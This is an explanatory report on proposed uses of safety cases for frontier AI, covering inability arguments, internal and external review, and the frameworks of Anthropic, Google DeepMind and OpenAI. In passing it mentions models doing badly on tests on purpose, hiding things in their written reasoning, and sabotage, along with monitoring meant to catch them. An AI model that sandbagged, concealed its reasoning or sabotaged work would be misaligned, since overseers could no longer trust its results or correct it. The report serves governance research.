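# Regulatory roles proposed for frontier AI safety cases in 2023 and 2024

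## What a safety case is and which decisions it was meant to inform

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore platforms and military equipment for decades. In 2023 and 2024, researchers, companies and governments proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones available. The proposed contents were fairly similar, but the proposals differed on who would read the safety case and what that reader could do if the argument was weak.

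Britain formally introduced the safety case in 1965 for the nuclear industry, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the standard licence for a British nuclear site still requires the operator to produce an adequate one. Offshore operators came under a similar duty after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster, which killed 167 people, and *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* now apply in British external waters. Writers on AI often cite railways as another example, but Britain replaced its rail safety case requirement with new rail safety regulations (ROGS) in April 2006, according to the Department for Transport's *Second post implementation review of the ROGS*.

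### The four components

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, is the source of much of the vocabulary for AI safety cases. It divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

The scope of a safety case sets out the conditions under which its argument holds. It specifies the system, who can use it and how they can access it, how long these conditions apply, and which changes would put the system outside the scope. For frontier AI, the scope tends to be very wide because millions of people may use one system for any purpose, and nobody can examine every possible misuse separately.

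The objectives define what "safe enough" means. A common choice is a risk threshold, a stated level of risk that the system must stay below. Other industries often set two thresholds. Risk above the upper one is unacceptable, risk below the lower one requires no further action, and for risk in between, the operator must take every reasonably practicable precaution. An objective can also be a qualitative standard or a comparison, such as requiring a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a human driver.

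Evidence can be almost anything observable that bears on the question, including test results, expert judgements, mathematical proofs and records of company procedure. The arguments connect the evidence to the objectives. The writer breaks the main claim into smaller claims that would together establish it, and keeps dividing those until each is specific enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly.

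A safety case differs from a checklist or a set of test results because it includes an argument. A completed checklist shows that the developer took the recommended steps, and test results show how the system scored, but the reader still has to guess why those steps or scores should be enough. Buhl and colleagues therefore require a claim about outcomes, namely that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. This is a stronger claim than that engineers followed a standard or used the best available tests. They also presume that the system is unsafe until someone gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. The developer therefore has the burden of persuading the decision-maker, and a gap in the evidence counts against deployment.

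A safety framework is a developer's company-wide plan for assessing and reducing risks across all its frontier systems, whereas a safety case concerns one system in one setting. Frameworks like those of 2024 typically name some dangerous capabilities, set a threshold for each, and list the extra precautions the company will take if a model crosses it. A developer could build a safety case on its framework by arguing that a new model crosses none of the thresholds, but that would show only that the company followed its own plan. The developer would also have to explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough to deploy. If the thresholds were far too high, the company could follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous model, and the safety case for that model ought to fail.

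### From document to decision

A safety case informs a decision in three steps. The developer writes the case, a reviewer checks it, and a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, acts on it. The reviewer may be an internal team, an outside auditor or a public body. Sometimes the same body, such as a regulator, both reviews the case and makes the decision.

The reviewer checks whether the smaller claims, if true, add up to the main one, and whether the evidence supports those smaller claims. For the second check, the reviewer may rerun selected tests instead of trusting the developer's figures. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body founded in 2023 to test and study advanced AI, shows the process as a loop. A red team (people whose job is to find flaws in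 the case) either returns the case to its writer with comments or passes it on to the decision-maker, who can also return it. A first rejection is therefore normal and need not be final.

Most AI proposals focused on the decision to deploy a system, which means releasing it to users or putting it to work on real tasks, inside or outside the company. A safety case can also inform other decisions. Management might want one before starting an expensive training run. An incident team that learns of a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, might check whether the existing case covers that kind of attack.

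People disagree about how early to start writing a safety case. Traditionally, the document starts with the first design and lasts until the plant is dismantled. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, criticize the AI literature for adopting the name without much of this practice. They say a typical AI safety case justifies a finished model on the ground that testing found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers also test their aircraft, but their confidence rests on design decisions made over years.

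The complaint is only partly fair to Buhl and colleagues, who want the developer to sketch the case when planning a training run and use the sketch to find missing safeguards. It is a fairer description of what most AI cases contain. More respect for the older discipline would not remove one reason for the difference, which is that AI developers have to train a system and then find out what it can do, whereas an aircraft designer knows what each part is for. Tests after training therefore matter more for AI than they would elsewhere. Even so, nuclear practice suggests how earlier decision points could work. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains in its inspectors' guide, *Safety cases*, that an early case is mostly a statement of intent and claims, and that the operator should have an adequate case for one stage before moving to the next. An AI developer could similarly write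 a thin case before training and a full one before release.

### A worked example

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model roughly like those of 2024. The sketch is an illustration, and they do not claim that a safety case of this form would be good enough, even for near-future systems.

The scope of the safety case includes the model, its training, who can use it and how its use is monitored. The model is a neural network with one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The developer trained it on web text, using 10^26 arithmetic operations, and then tuned it with human feedback to be helpful, harmless and honest. Anyone with a free online account can use it through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that runs on the developer's machines. An AI assistant monitors the traffic and reports suspected violations of the usage policy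 to a staff member.

The objective is that the model should not pose unacceptable risk, which the sketch defines as a probability of at least 10^-7 (one in ten million) per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

Nuclear regulation gives a rough sense of how strict this is. The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) sets two levels for the yearly risk that accidents at a site will kill 100 or more people through radiation. Above 10^-5 the risk is unacceptable, and below 10^-7 inspectors should not press for further improvement. The AI sketch's threshold for unacceptable risk is therefore a hundred times lower than the nuclear one, for an event that kills ten times as many people.

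A nuclear operator has some way of estimating such numbers, because its analysts can combine the failure rates of individual safety measures into an estimate for the whole plant. AI developers had no comparable method in 2024, and they could not rely on observation alone. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly rate of catastrophe is below 10^-7 would take about 30 million years of operation without one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) therefore makes "no unacceptable cyber risk" its top claim, since a figure would suggest a precision that nobody could deliver. The paper acknowledges that a verbal standard leaves a great deal to interpretation, so two competent reviewers could disagree about whether the same case passes. Buhl and colleagues themselves expected early cases to use broad verbal objectives, and the 10^-7 is best taken as an example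 of the form an objective might have one day.

To meet the objective, the sketch uses an inability argument, the claim that a system is safe because it cannot cause serious harm even if it tries. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, had named this as one of four types, alongside arguments from control, trustworthiness and deference. The developer lists a number of red lines, each a dangerous capability that the model must not have, and offers evidence that it has none of them. The evidence consists of:

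- a report on how the developer identified the risks, with outside verification
- the results of consulting named experts about where the red lines should lie
- the methods, scripts and results of capability evaluations, which test whether a system can do something dangerous
- a report from external red-teamers
- a forecast of how far later improvements could raise the model's capabilities

The template by Goemans and colleagues shows what the argument in the middle would look like for one risk, cyberattacks. It first divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each specify an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the AI system helps a person without technical training find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer looks for the easiest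 such scenarios, reasoning that a system that does not help with these is unlikely to help much with harder ones.

The developer cannot run a real attack on a power grid as a test, so it next picks proxy tasks. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a deliberately weakened computer system. Finally, the developer measures performance in several set-ups, such as the AI system working alone and people using it as an aid. The chain ends in a claim that a test can settle, such as that the system did not beat the apprentice's score on a set of vulnerability-discovery tasks.

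Each step in this argument depends on a further assumption. The list of scenarios must be complete, the exercises must resemble real attacks, and the testers must have drawn out everything the system can do. If any of these assumptions is false, the conclusion can be wrong even when the scores are accurate. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* notes that anyone who cites capability evaluations to show that a system is safe is already making this argument, usually without writing it down. AISI adds that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the thresholds. A small error in the test then matters more, and a very capable system might do badly on purpose.

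The template is weakest on novel attacks, because nobody can list scenarios that nobody has thought of. It relies instead on monitoring after deployment, a procedure for revising the case, and evidence that the developer would respond effectively. Feakins and colleagues object that the template links the claim about novel attacks directly to its evidence, with no argument in between. The omission matters because good monitoring shows that the developer would probably notice a new kind of attack, not that the system cannot enable one. Writing out the argument in full would have required addressing that difference.

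The last part of the example deals with how models improve after release, as users find better prompts and programmers build better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. The sketch includes two buffers for such changes. One allows for a year of expected improvement from prompting and scaffolding. The other allows for additional training, up to 10% of the original training computation, here 10^25 operations. Once improvements have used up these buffers, the developer must prepare a new safety case. The developer could therefore need a new case without changing the model itself, if the scaffolding improved faster than expected.

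A change in how people access the model would matter too. The sketch covers use through an API, and publishing the model for download would be a different context because the developer could never recall it. The argument depends very little on the monitoring assistant. If the model cannot cause serious harm, that remains true when the assistant fails. If a later version crossed a red line, the developer would have to argue from its safeguards, and the assistant's failure rate would become one of the most important numbers in the document.

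### The proposed roles

If a reviewer reads the case for this model and concludes that the cyber exercises were too easy to show anything, what happens next depends on who the reviewer is. Buhl and colleagues describe uses for safety cases inside the company, voluntary sharing with governments, and several uses in regulation. They treat licensing as one way of checking compliance with the law, but the table below lists it separately because a licensing authority can stop an activity before it begins.

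| Role | Who reads the case | What power the reader has | What happens if the case fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal decision | The developer's review team, then its senior management | Can hold back training or deployment under company rules | The writers revise the case or the company holds the system back; no outsider enforces this |
| Voluntary sharing | A government institute, in confidence | Can comment and advise | The developer decides whether to act on the objections |
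| Compulsory report | A regulator | Can require the document, but cannot penalise the developer or restrict deployment because of its contents | Deployment can go ahead, and the regulator knows about the weakness |
| Compliance check | A regulator that enforces a legal duty to manage risk | Can find the developer in breach of the duty | The developer faces whatever orders or penalties the law provides |
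| Licence | A licensing authority | Can refuse permission in advance | Training or deployment remains unlawful |
| Evidence after harm | A regulator or a court | Can judge whether the developer took reasonable care | The developer may be liable for the harm |

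## How a developer would use a safety case to decide on its own deployment

A developer can use a safety case even if no law requires one. The company writes the case, checks it and decides whether to release the system under its own rules. Buhl and colleagues treat this as a form of self-regulation. It is the easiest of the proposed roles to start because it needs no new public body, but the company that controls every step also stands to gain from the release.

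### The internal procedure

In the process Buhl and colleagues sketched in 2024, a designated team writes the safety case and a separate internal team reviews it. Once the reviewers approve the case, senior management decides whether to deploy. Management can still decide against deployment, because the case is an important input to its decision but not the only one.

The safety case writers sketch the argument before training, which can help them identify safeguards that have to be built into the model itself, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. From then on, they also keep the records that they will later cite as evidence.

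After release, the developer keeps comparing the case with what happens. If the argument relies on the model refusing a certain share of harmful requests, the developer measures the share it actually refuses. Buhl and colleagues suggest updating the case at regular intervals or when a preset trigger occurs, such as a new jailbreak or a large improvement in what users can get the model to do. The case for the hypothetical model described earlier has two such triggers, since it lapses once better scaffolding or extra training has used up the allowance made for it.

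### Purposes and costs

The most obvious purpose of an internal safety case is to inform major decisions, such as whether to start a training run or release a system. Buhl and colleagues add that the development team can use the case to manage risk continuously, tracking how safe the system is and which safeguards it still lacks. They also say the company can show the case to governments, users and businesses that build on its model, to give them a reason to trust the company. Aerospace and self-driving car companies already use safety cases for all three purposes.

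Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with a looser process in which teams pass around separate pieces of evidence. A safety case combines this evidence into one assessment, so an executive does not have to work out alone what a table of cyber scores, a red-team report and a forecast mean together. It also makes hidden assumptions explicit, so colleagues can challenge them. If a safeguard later stops working, the company can trace which claims depended on it.

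Their other main reason is flexibility. The procedure does not prescribe any particular test, so a developer can use the same teams and steps to argue that today's model is unable to cause serious harm and, later, that safeguards make a more dangerous successor safe enough to deploy.

Using one document both to decide and to reassure can cause problems, however. Writers who expect outsiders to read the case have a motive to play down its weakest parts. Outsiders may also be unable to tell what the document was for. When Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed a safety case published by Google DeepMind, they could not establish whether it had informed a deployment decision or was only research (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). A reader would reasonably trust the company's decision more if the case had informed it.

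Buhl and colleagues concede that safety cases burden developers in two ways. First, a convincing case requires fairly good risk management, which some developers would have to pay for. The researchers argue that this should add little expense for a company that already keeps the promises made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where 16 companies agreed to manage the risks of their systems. Second, developers must keep records and turn them into an argument. Templates and industry-wide guidance could reduce this work.

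Anthropic's first attempt suggests that the documentation can take a lot of work even for a company with an established safety programme. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that the company's model Claude Opus 4 would, on its own initiative, do something that contributed to a later catastrophe. The report avoids the term "safety case" because it does not claim to have met a preset level of risk, but it serves much the same purpose. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) said that the work took about six months. Most of the recent effort had gone into finding out who inside the company would notice if the model misbehaved, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond, which required the team to talk to hundreds of people.

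Those conversations also produced much of the benefit. The team learned that a problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, mattered in two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe it was studying. A developer that filled in a template without having the conversations would have saved most of the money but missed the problem.

To inform a release, a safety case must also be ready in time. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and the report followed in October, which was acceptable for a trial but too late to help decide whether to launch. Bowman expected later reports to be faster. Anthropic had prepared the report for Claude Opus 4.6 by the model's launch in February 2026 and planned to publish it shortly afterwards.

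### The commitment not to deploy

Buhl and colleagues want developers to commit to releasing each future generation of systems only if its safety case has satisfied internal reviewers. They add that developers could consider starting with the next generation, because its capabilities are uncertain. Without such a commitment, management could release a system even after its safety case had failed review.

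The same paper advises decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust, and suggests that new review bodies might at first only give advice. Its recommendation to make release depend on a safety case is compatible with this advice if a pass is necessary for release but not sufficient. A crude early case could then stop a bad release, but management would still need other grounds for approving a good one. Busy executives would probably not keep to that distinction, since a pass from the review team is a convenient reason to stop asking questions.

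The commitment would also put more pressure on the reviewers, because executives who could no longer launch without their approval would have more reason to influence them. It would then matter a great deal who hires the reviewers, sets their deadlines and can move them to another job.

### Independence and expertise

Everyone in this procedure works for a company that wants to release its products. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that the people who develop a model often also evaluate it. They have strong incentives to release it quickly and may play down worrying results, perhaps without realising it. A pause would be extremely costly, so staff also have a motive to conclude that the existing safeguards are good enough.

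Giving the review to a separate team helps with this, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that independent reviewers tend to have less time and less direct experience with the models. An internal safety team has the experience, but its members work alongside the people whose argument they are judging. In the imaginary cyber case, a reviewer must decide whether better scaffolding would have raised the model's score, and the people who built the scaffolding are likely to be the best able to answer that.

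The first remedy that Buhl and colleagues mention is the Three Lines Model, a way of dividing responsibility for risk that is especially common in finance. The first line is the managers who make the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists in risk and compliance, who support and challenge those managers. The third line is internal auditors, who are independent of management and tell the board of directors whether the other two lines are doing their jobs.

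Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, described who would fill these positions at an AI company. Research leads and product managers would form the first line, under an executive such as the chief technology officer. The second line would consist mainly of a risk management team and legal and compliance staff. A developer could use this structure for a safety case by having the research side write it, the risk team review it and the auditors check that the reviews were sound.

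This arrangement may assign the review to people who are unable to do it. Schuett advises against giving second-line duties to technical safety teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. But lawyers and general risk managers would struggle to judge whether a hacking exercise was too easy. Critics of the model in banking complain that second-line staff often lack the skills to challenge the first line, grow too close to the people making the profits, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

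There is also little evidence that the model works, and Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. For example, a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though a perceived decline is weak evidence of fewer accidents. The model's popularity doesn't show that it works either, because companies may keep it out of habit.

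There is still a good argument for the auditors, because outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. In Schuett's description, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. An auditor could examine the cyber case without repeating the exercises, by asking who chose them, how long the reviewers had, and whether anyone had pressed the reviewers to approve the case. An engineer whose warning had led to no action could also take it to the auditors, who could pass it to the board without making sensitive information public.

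Schuett acknowledged that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors and that few people know both auditing and AI. He also found no sign that frontier developers had an internal audit function or a board committee for risk. Anthropic still lacked such a committee when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the company's arrangements. Schuett concluded that developers should set up internal audit but that society should not let them "grade their own homework" indefinitely.

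An ethics board, a committee meant to promote ethical conduct in a company, could provide more independence. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) compares boards inside and outside the company. An internal board gets information more easily, but management can dissolve it, and its decisions are very hard to make legally binding. A contract can oblige the company to follow an external board's decisions, but a company that ignored them would only be liable for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues also expect few companies to accept such a contract.

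The record of such boards is discouraging. The AI ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, had only two official meetings a year. Nine of its eleven members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. A board that meets so rarely could do little with a safety case whose main evidence arrives in the last weeks before a launch. It might even do harm, since Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board to do it.

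### Commissioned outside reviews

A developer can also pay for or invite a review by outsiders. Buhl and colleagues suggest that outsiders could supply evidence, answer a specific question such as whether an evaluation gives the same result when repeated, or review the whole case for the board. Since 2024, outsiders have found errors despite knowing less about the system than the developer does.

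Anthropic invited such a review of its 2025 trial report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. One question concerned the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Monitoring depends partly on that reasoning, which becomes less informative if training has taught the model to hide things there. Anthropic at first told the reviewers that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company looked again when the reviewers asked for details, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The reviewers' significant objections fell from six to three over successive drafts.

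Anthropic's own stress-testing team reviewed the report separately from METR, and both groups agreed that the risk was low but doubted some of the arguments. METR depended heavily on Anthropic's cooperation. It could not directly verify some of the figures it received, and it interviewed only one employee to check the company's answers. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic read the review before publication, although Anthropic changed nothing. The process took more than two months.

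A later review better tests what passing should mean. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems automating research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Among other problems, the claim relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because further evidence had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6. If METR's verdict on the original report had controlled the launch, the case would have failed, and a model that METR later judged to pose very little risk of this kind would have had to wait. Such a delay is a real drawback of placing the burden of proof on the developer, but the rule is meant to make developers wait in cases like this one, because the evidence that settled the matter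 did not exist when Anthropic had to decide.

Outside review is slower when the developer cooperates less. Barrett and colleagues had only limited contact with Google DeepMind, and six of them each spent about a day a week for three months on a single round of comments, or roughly four person-months. They found that the published case did not define "severe harm" or make clear which teams inside Google would use the model. With close contact, they could have returned the case early and asked for the missing material. They did not know whether a review could be much quicker, but they expected developers under commercial pressure to want a faster one.

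A company also has to choose to use outside reviewers. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

### The imaginary case and a launch date

Suppose the company behind the imaginary trillion-parameter model has announced a launch date six weeks away. The writers submit their safety case. On the vulnerability-discovery tasks, the model scored a little below the cybersecurity apprentice who serves as the benchmark, so it has not crossed the red line. A reviewer suspects that the testers gave the model poor tools and wants them to build better scaffolding and rerun the tasks, which they say will take two months.

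The obvious compromise is a shorter rerun, but this weakens the case in a way that is easy to miss. Testers with less time find fewer ways to draw out what a model can do, so its scores tend to be lower. An inability argument counts low scores in favour of release, so a lack of testing time can appear as evidence that the model is safe when it should count against the developer.

Suppose instead that the full rerun goes ahead and the model beats the apprentice. The writers could argue that an apprentice was too cautious a benchmark because real attacks on power grids need far more skill. They might be right, but nobody would have raised the point if the model had scored lower. They could also cut the allowance for future scaffolding improvements from a year to three months and promise a new case when that period ends. All of this could happen without anyone lying, and the executives at the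 end of the process would still see a completed case with the reviewers' approval.

The numerical objective would give the reviewers little protection, because nobody can measure whether the model meets it. A few days before a launch the company has already advertised, they would have to tell their colleagues that they no longer find the argument convincing.

OpenAI has tested models under time pressure. In July 2024 the Sun Journal carried a Washington Post story in which a member of the company's preparedness team said that the evaluations of GPT-4o took one week. The employee said this was enough time to complete the tests but acknowledged that the schedule had been "squeezed". The following year City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, citing the Financial Times, reported that testers sometimes had less than a week for a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4.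 A schedule of days leaves no time for a reviewer to send a safety case back and see a serious revision, though short tests are not necessarily bad, especially as companies automate more of the work.

Starting the safety case early offers some protection. If the company sets its red lines and the amount of testing before training, nobody yet knows which choices will help the launch, and the writers have to justify any later change. Internal audit could also take the reviewers' objections straight to the board, so that directors do not hear of them only from executives who want to launch.

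Suppose that eight months after release, users have built scaffolding good enough to use up the allowance for improvement, and the developer must write a new safety case. The company now has little reason to hurry, because it keeps earning money from the model during the review, whereas the review before launch delayed its income. The commitment that Buhl and colleagues propose covers only the decision to deploy, so a developer that adopted it would also need a rule for systems already in use, such as a date after which it restricts access if the new case has not passed.

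## What Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI said they would do with safety cases

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published safety frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024. All three set conditions for halting development or deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but they promised little more than to explore outside oversight. They differed over what should qualify a model for release. By late 2024, Anthropic required an "affirmative case", Google DeepMind listed a safety case as one possible precaution, and OpenAI required low enough scores in a set of risk categories. OpenAI did not propose safety cases until September 2026, when it proposed them for training.

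### Anthropic's affirmative cases

Anthropic's framework groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter controls at higher levels. At first the company relied on tests chosen in advance to show when a model needed the next level. In October 2024 it replaced them with an affirmative case that the model was still far enough from the relevant capability thresholds. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It also says that safety case methods inspired the new procedure.

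This kind of affirmative case is an inability argument. The 2024 policy required a different argument once a model could automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic would have to identify the most pressing risks of the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic reasoned that a model this capable might advance AI faster than anyone could assess the dangers. It expected that the model might need safeguards at ASL-4 or above, which the company had not yet defined.

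Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, would decide whether the company's assessments were adequate after hearing from internal critics and outside experts. Anthropic would publish key information about evaluations and deployment, without the sensitive details.

In November 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of what an ASL-4 safety case might contain. For each one, it imagined a set of future research results and considered whether they would be enough to rule out sabotage by the model. The first relies on examining the model's internal workings, the second on monitoring and restrictions that would catch a model trying to do harm, and the third on whether training gave the model any incentive to do so. The sketches were research and did not commit Anthropic to writing such a case by a certain date or to having a particular party approve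 it.

The policy changed before any model formally triggered the second kind of affirmative case. In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold for AI research into a lower one for automating entry-level work and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but acknowledged that by February 2026 ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than the company liked. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was sensible, because staff could work on the safety argument without first settling whether the policy required it.

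Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It kept the idea that developers should argue for the safety of their systems, but moved it into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

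Under these recommendations, a developer whose systems can automate research should make a strong argument that neither outsiders, nor its employees, nor the models are likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should even consider misuse by the company's chief executive. Anthropic says that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay development or deployment if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and no competitor is close. It also promises a delay if all competitors at that level can make strong arguments for safety and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances.

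The threshold for these demands is higher than the one for the affirmative case, which would have been triggered in 2024 by a model that could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Under the July 2026 policy, the demands apply if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of automated research.

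### The Risk Reports

Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company has to present the evidence for and against serious risk, estimate what risk remains after safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify it. This objective is looser than the 2024 one because a model could pose more risk than Anthropic once considered acceptable and still pass if the company judged the benefits large enough.

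Anthropic's experts draft the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide how to proceed with development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report if Anthropic's argument depends heavily on the claim that competitors' systems would pose much of the risk anyway. This is a useful safeguard, since a company can make that argument about almost any model.

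Anthropic can release a model between scheduled reports, but it must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. Staff may therefore have been using the model for weeks before the analysis appears.

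Outsiders see more than they did under the 2024 policy. Anthropic publishes the reports, discloses where it has removed material and gives the full text to at least 200 employees. It must obtain a full external review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusion. The reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, by which time the chief executive has usually made the decision. Anthropic says it wants to move towards finishing external review before the board's review.

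Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) looks much like a safety case. Its section on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue unintended goals, presents a core argument with eight numbered claims, several of them divided into smaller ones. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that the list of threats is good enough. The report also describes the argument's limitations and the review before internal deployment.

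METR examined a different section, on automated research, with access to a private version and other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, about three months after the report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

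Critics disagree about whether the rewrite was an improvement. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the greater transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It favors honesty about constraints over promises that a company will not keep, but raises the concern that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Both the praise for transparency and the objection about broken promises seem right, because Anthropic now writes better safety arguments and shows them to more people but has promised less about what happens if an argument fails.

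In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The 2024 policy would have required an affirmative case for a model past either AI research threshold. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans closer internal monitoring, ambitious security projects and externally reviewed Risk Reports, but says that it cannot on its own guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

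Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes the company's recent actions as voluntary. They include giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. So Anthropic was willing to hold models back after giving up its broader promise to do so. But the company's leaders can end a voluntary pause whenever they want, whereas people could have held Anthropic to a written rule about failed safety cases.

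### Google DeepMind's deployment level

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 identified Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. It also described four levels of deployment safeguards, numbered 0 to 3, with Level 2 titled "safety case with red team validation".

At this level, staff would first use a safety case to decide how well the safeguards had to resist misuse, given the model's capability and how people would use it. The company would then deploy the model only after showing, with evidence from red-team attacks, that its safeguards met that target. This differs slightly from Buhl and colleagues' design, in which the safety case is an argument that the system has met its objective.

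The first version of the framework listed the safety case as an option but did not yet require anyone to produce one. It did not specify which capabilities required level 2. Google DeepMind planned to decide this later, saying that it had to balance precautions against access and innovation and needed to understand the risks better. The framework also did not name a body to approve the safety case. The company was still exploring whom to alert when a model reached a threshold and how to involve independent third parties.

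The second version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, made a safety case a condition of general release for any model that reached a Critical Capability Level for misuse. Developers had to write the case along with the safeguards, and a corporate governance body had to find it adequate before the model could be made generally available. Google DeepMind named several internal councils that could review its response to such a model. It also said it aimed to inform governments if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, which is a weaker promise than sending them the safety case.

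In September 2025 the company extended the reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. This mattered because a model can do damage inside a company even if customers never use it.

Google DeepMind strengthened its commitment over these versions, while Anthropic made its own conditional. But Google DeepMind's February 2025 text presented the precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that the company's adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic made a similar argument about competitors in 2026. Barrett and colleagues also found that outsiders have trouble checking how Google DeepMind uses its safety cases.

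### OpenAI's scores and its turn to safety cases

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 did not require a safety case. The company rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It could deploy a model only if every score was medium or lower after safeguards, and could develop it further only if every score was high or lower. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi welcomed having one threshold for deployment and another for further training.

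A Preparedness team ran the evaluations and wrote the reports. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed them, and OpenAI's leadership made the decision, which the board could reverse. This resembles the procedure for a safety case, but nobody had to explain why a model with a medium score was safe enough to release. OpenAI came closer to requiring such an argument at the critical level, where it wanted dependable evidence that a model would not begin critically dangerous tasks unless explicitly instructed to, but it did not ask for a safety case.

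OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, adding written reports on whether the safeguards for a highly capable model were sufficient. This brought the process closer to a safety case. But OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2025) that it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as AI systems were approaching them.

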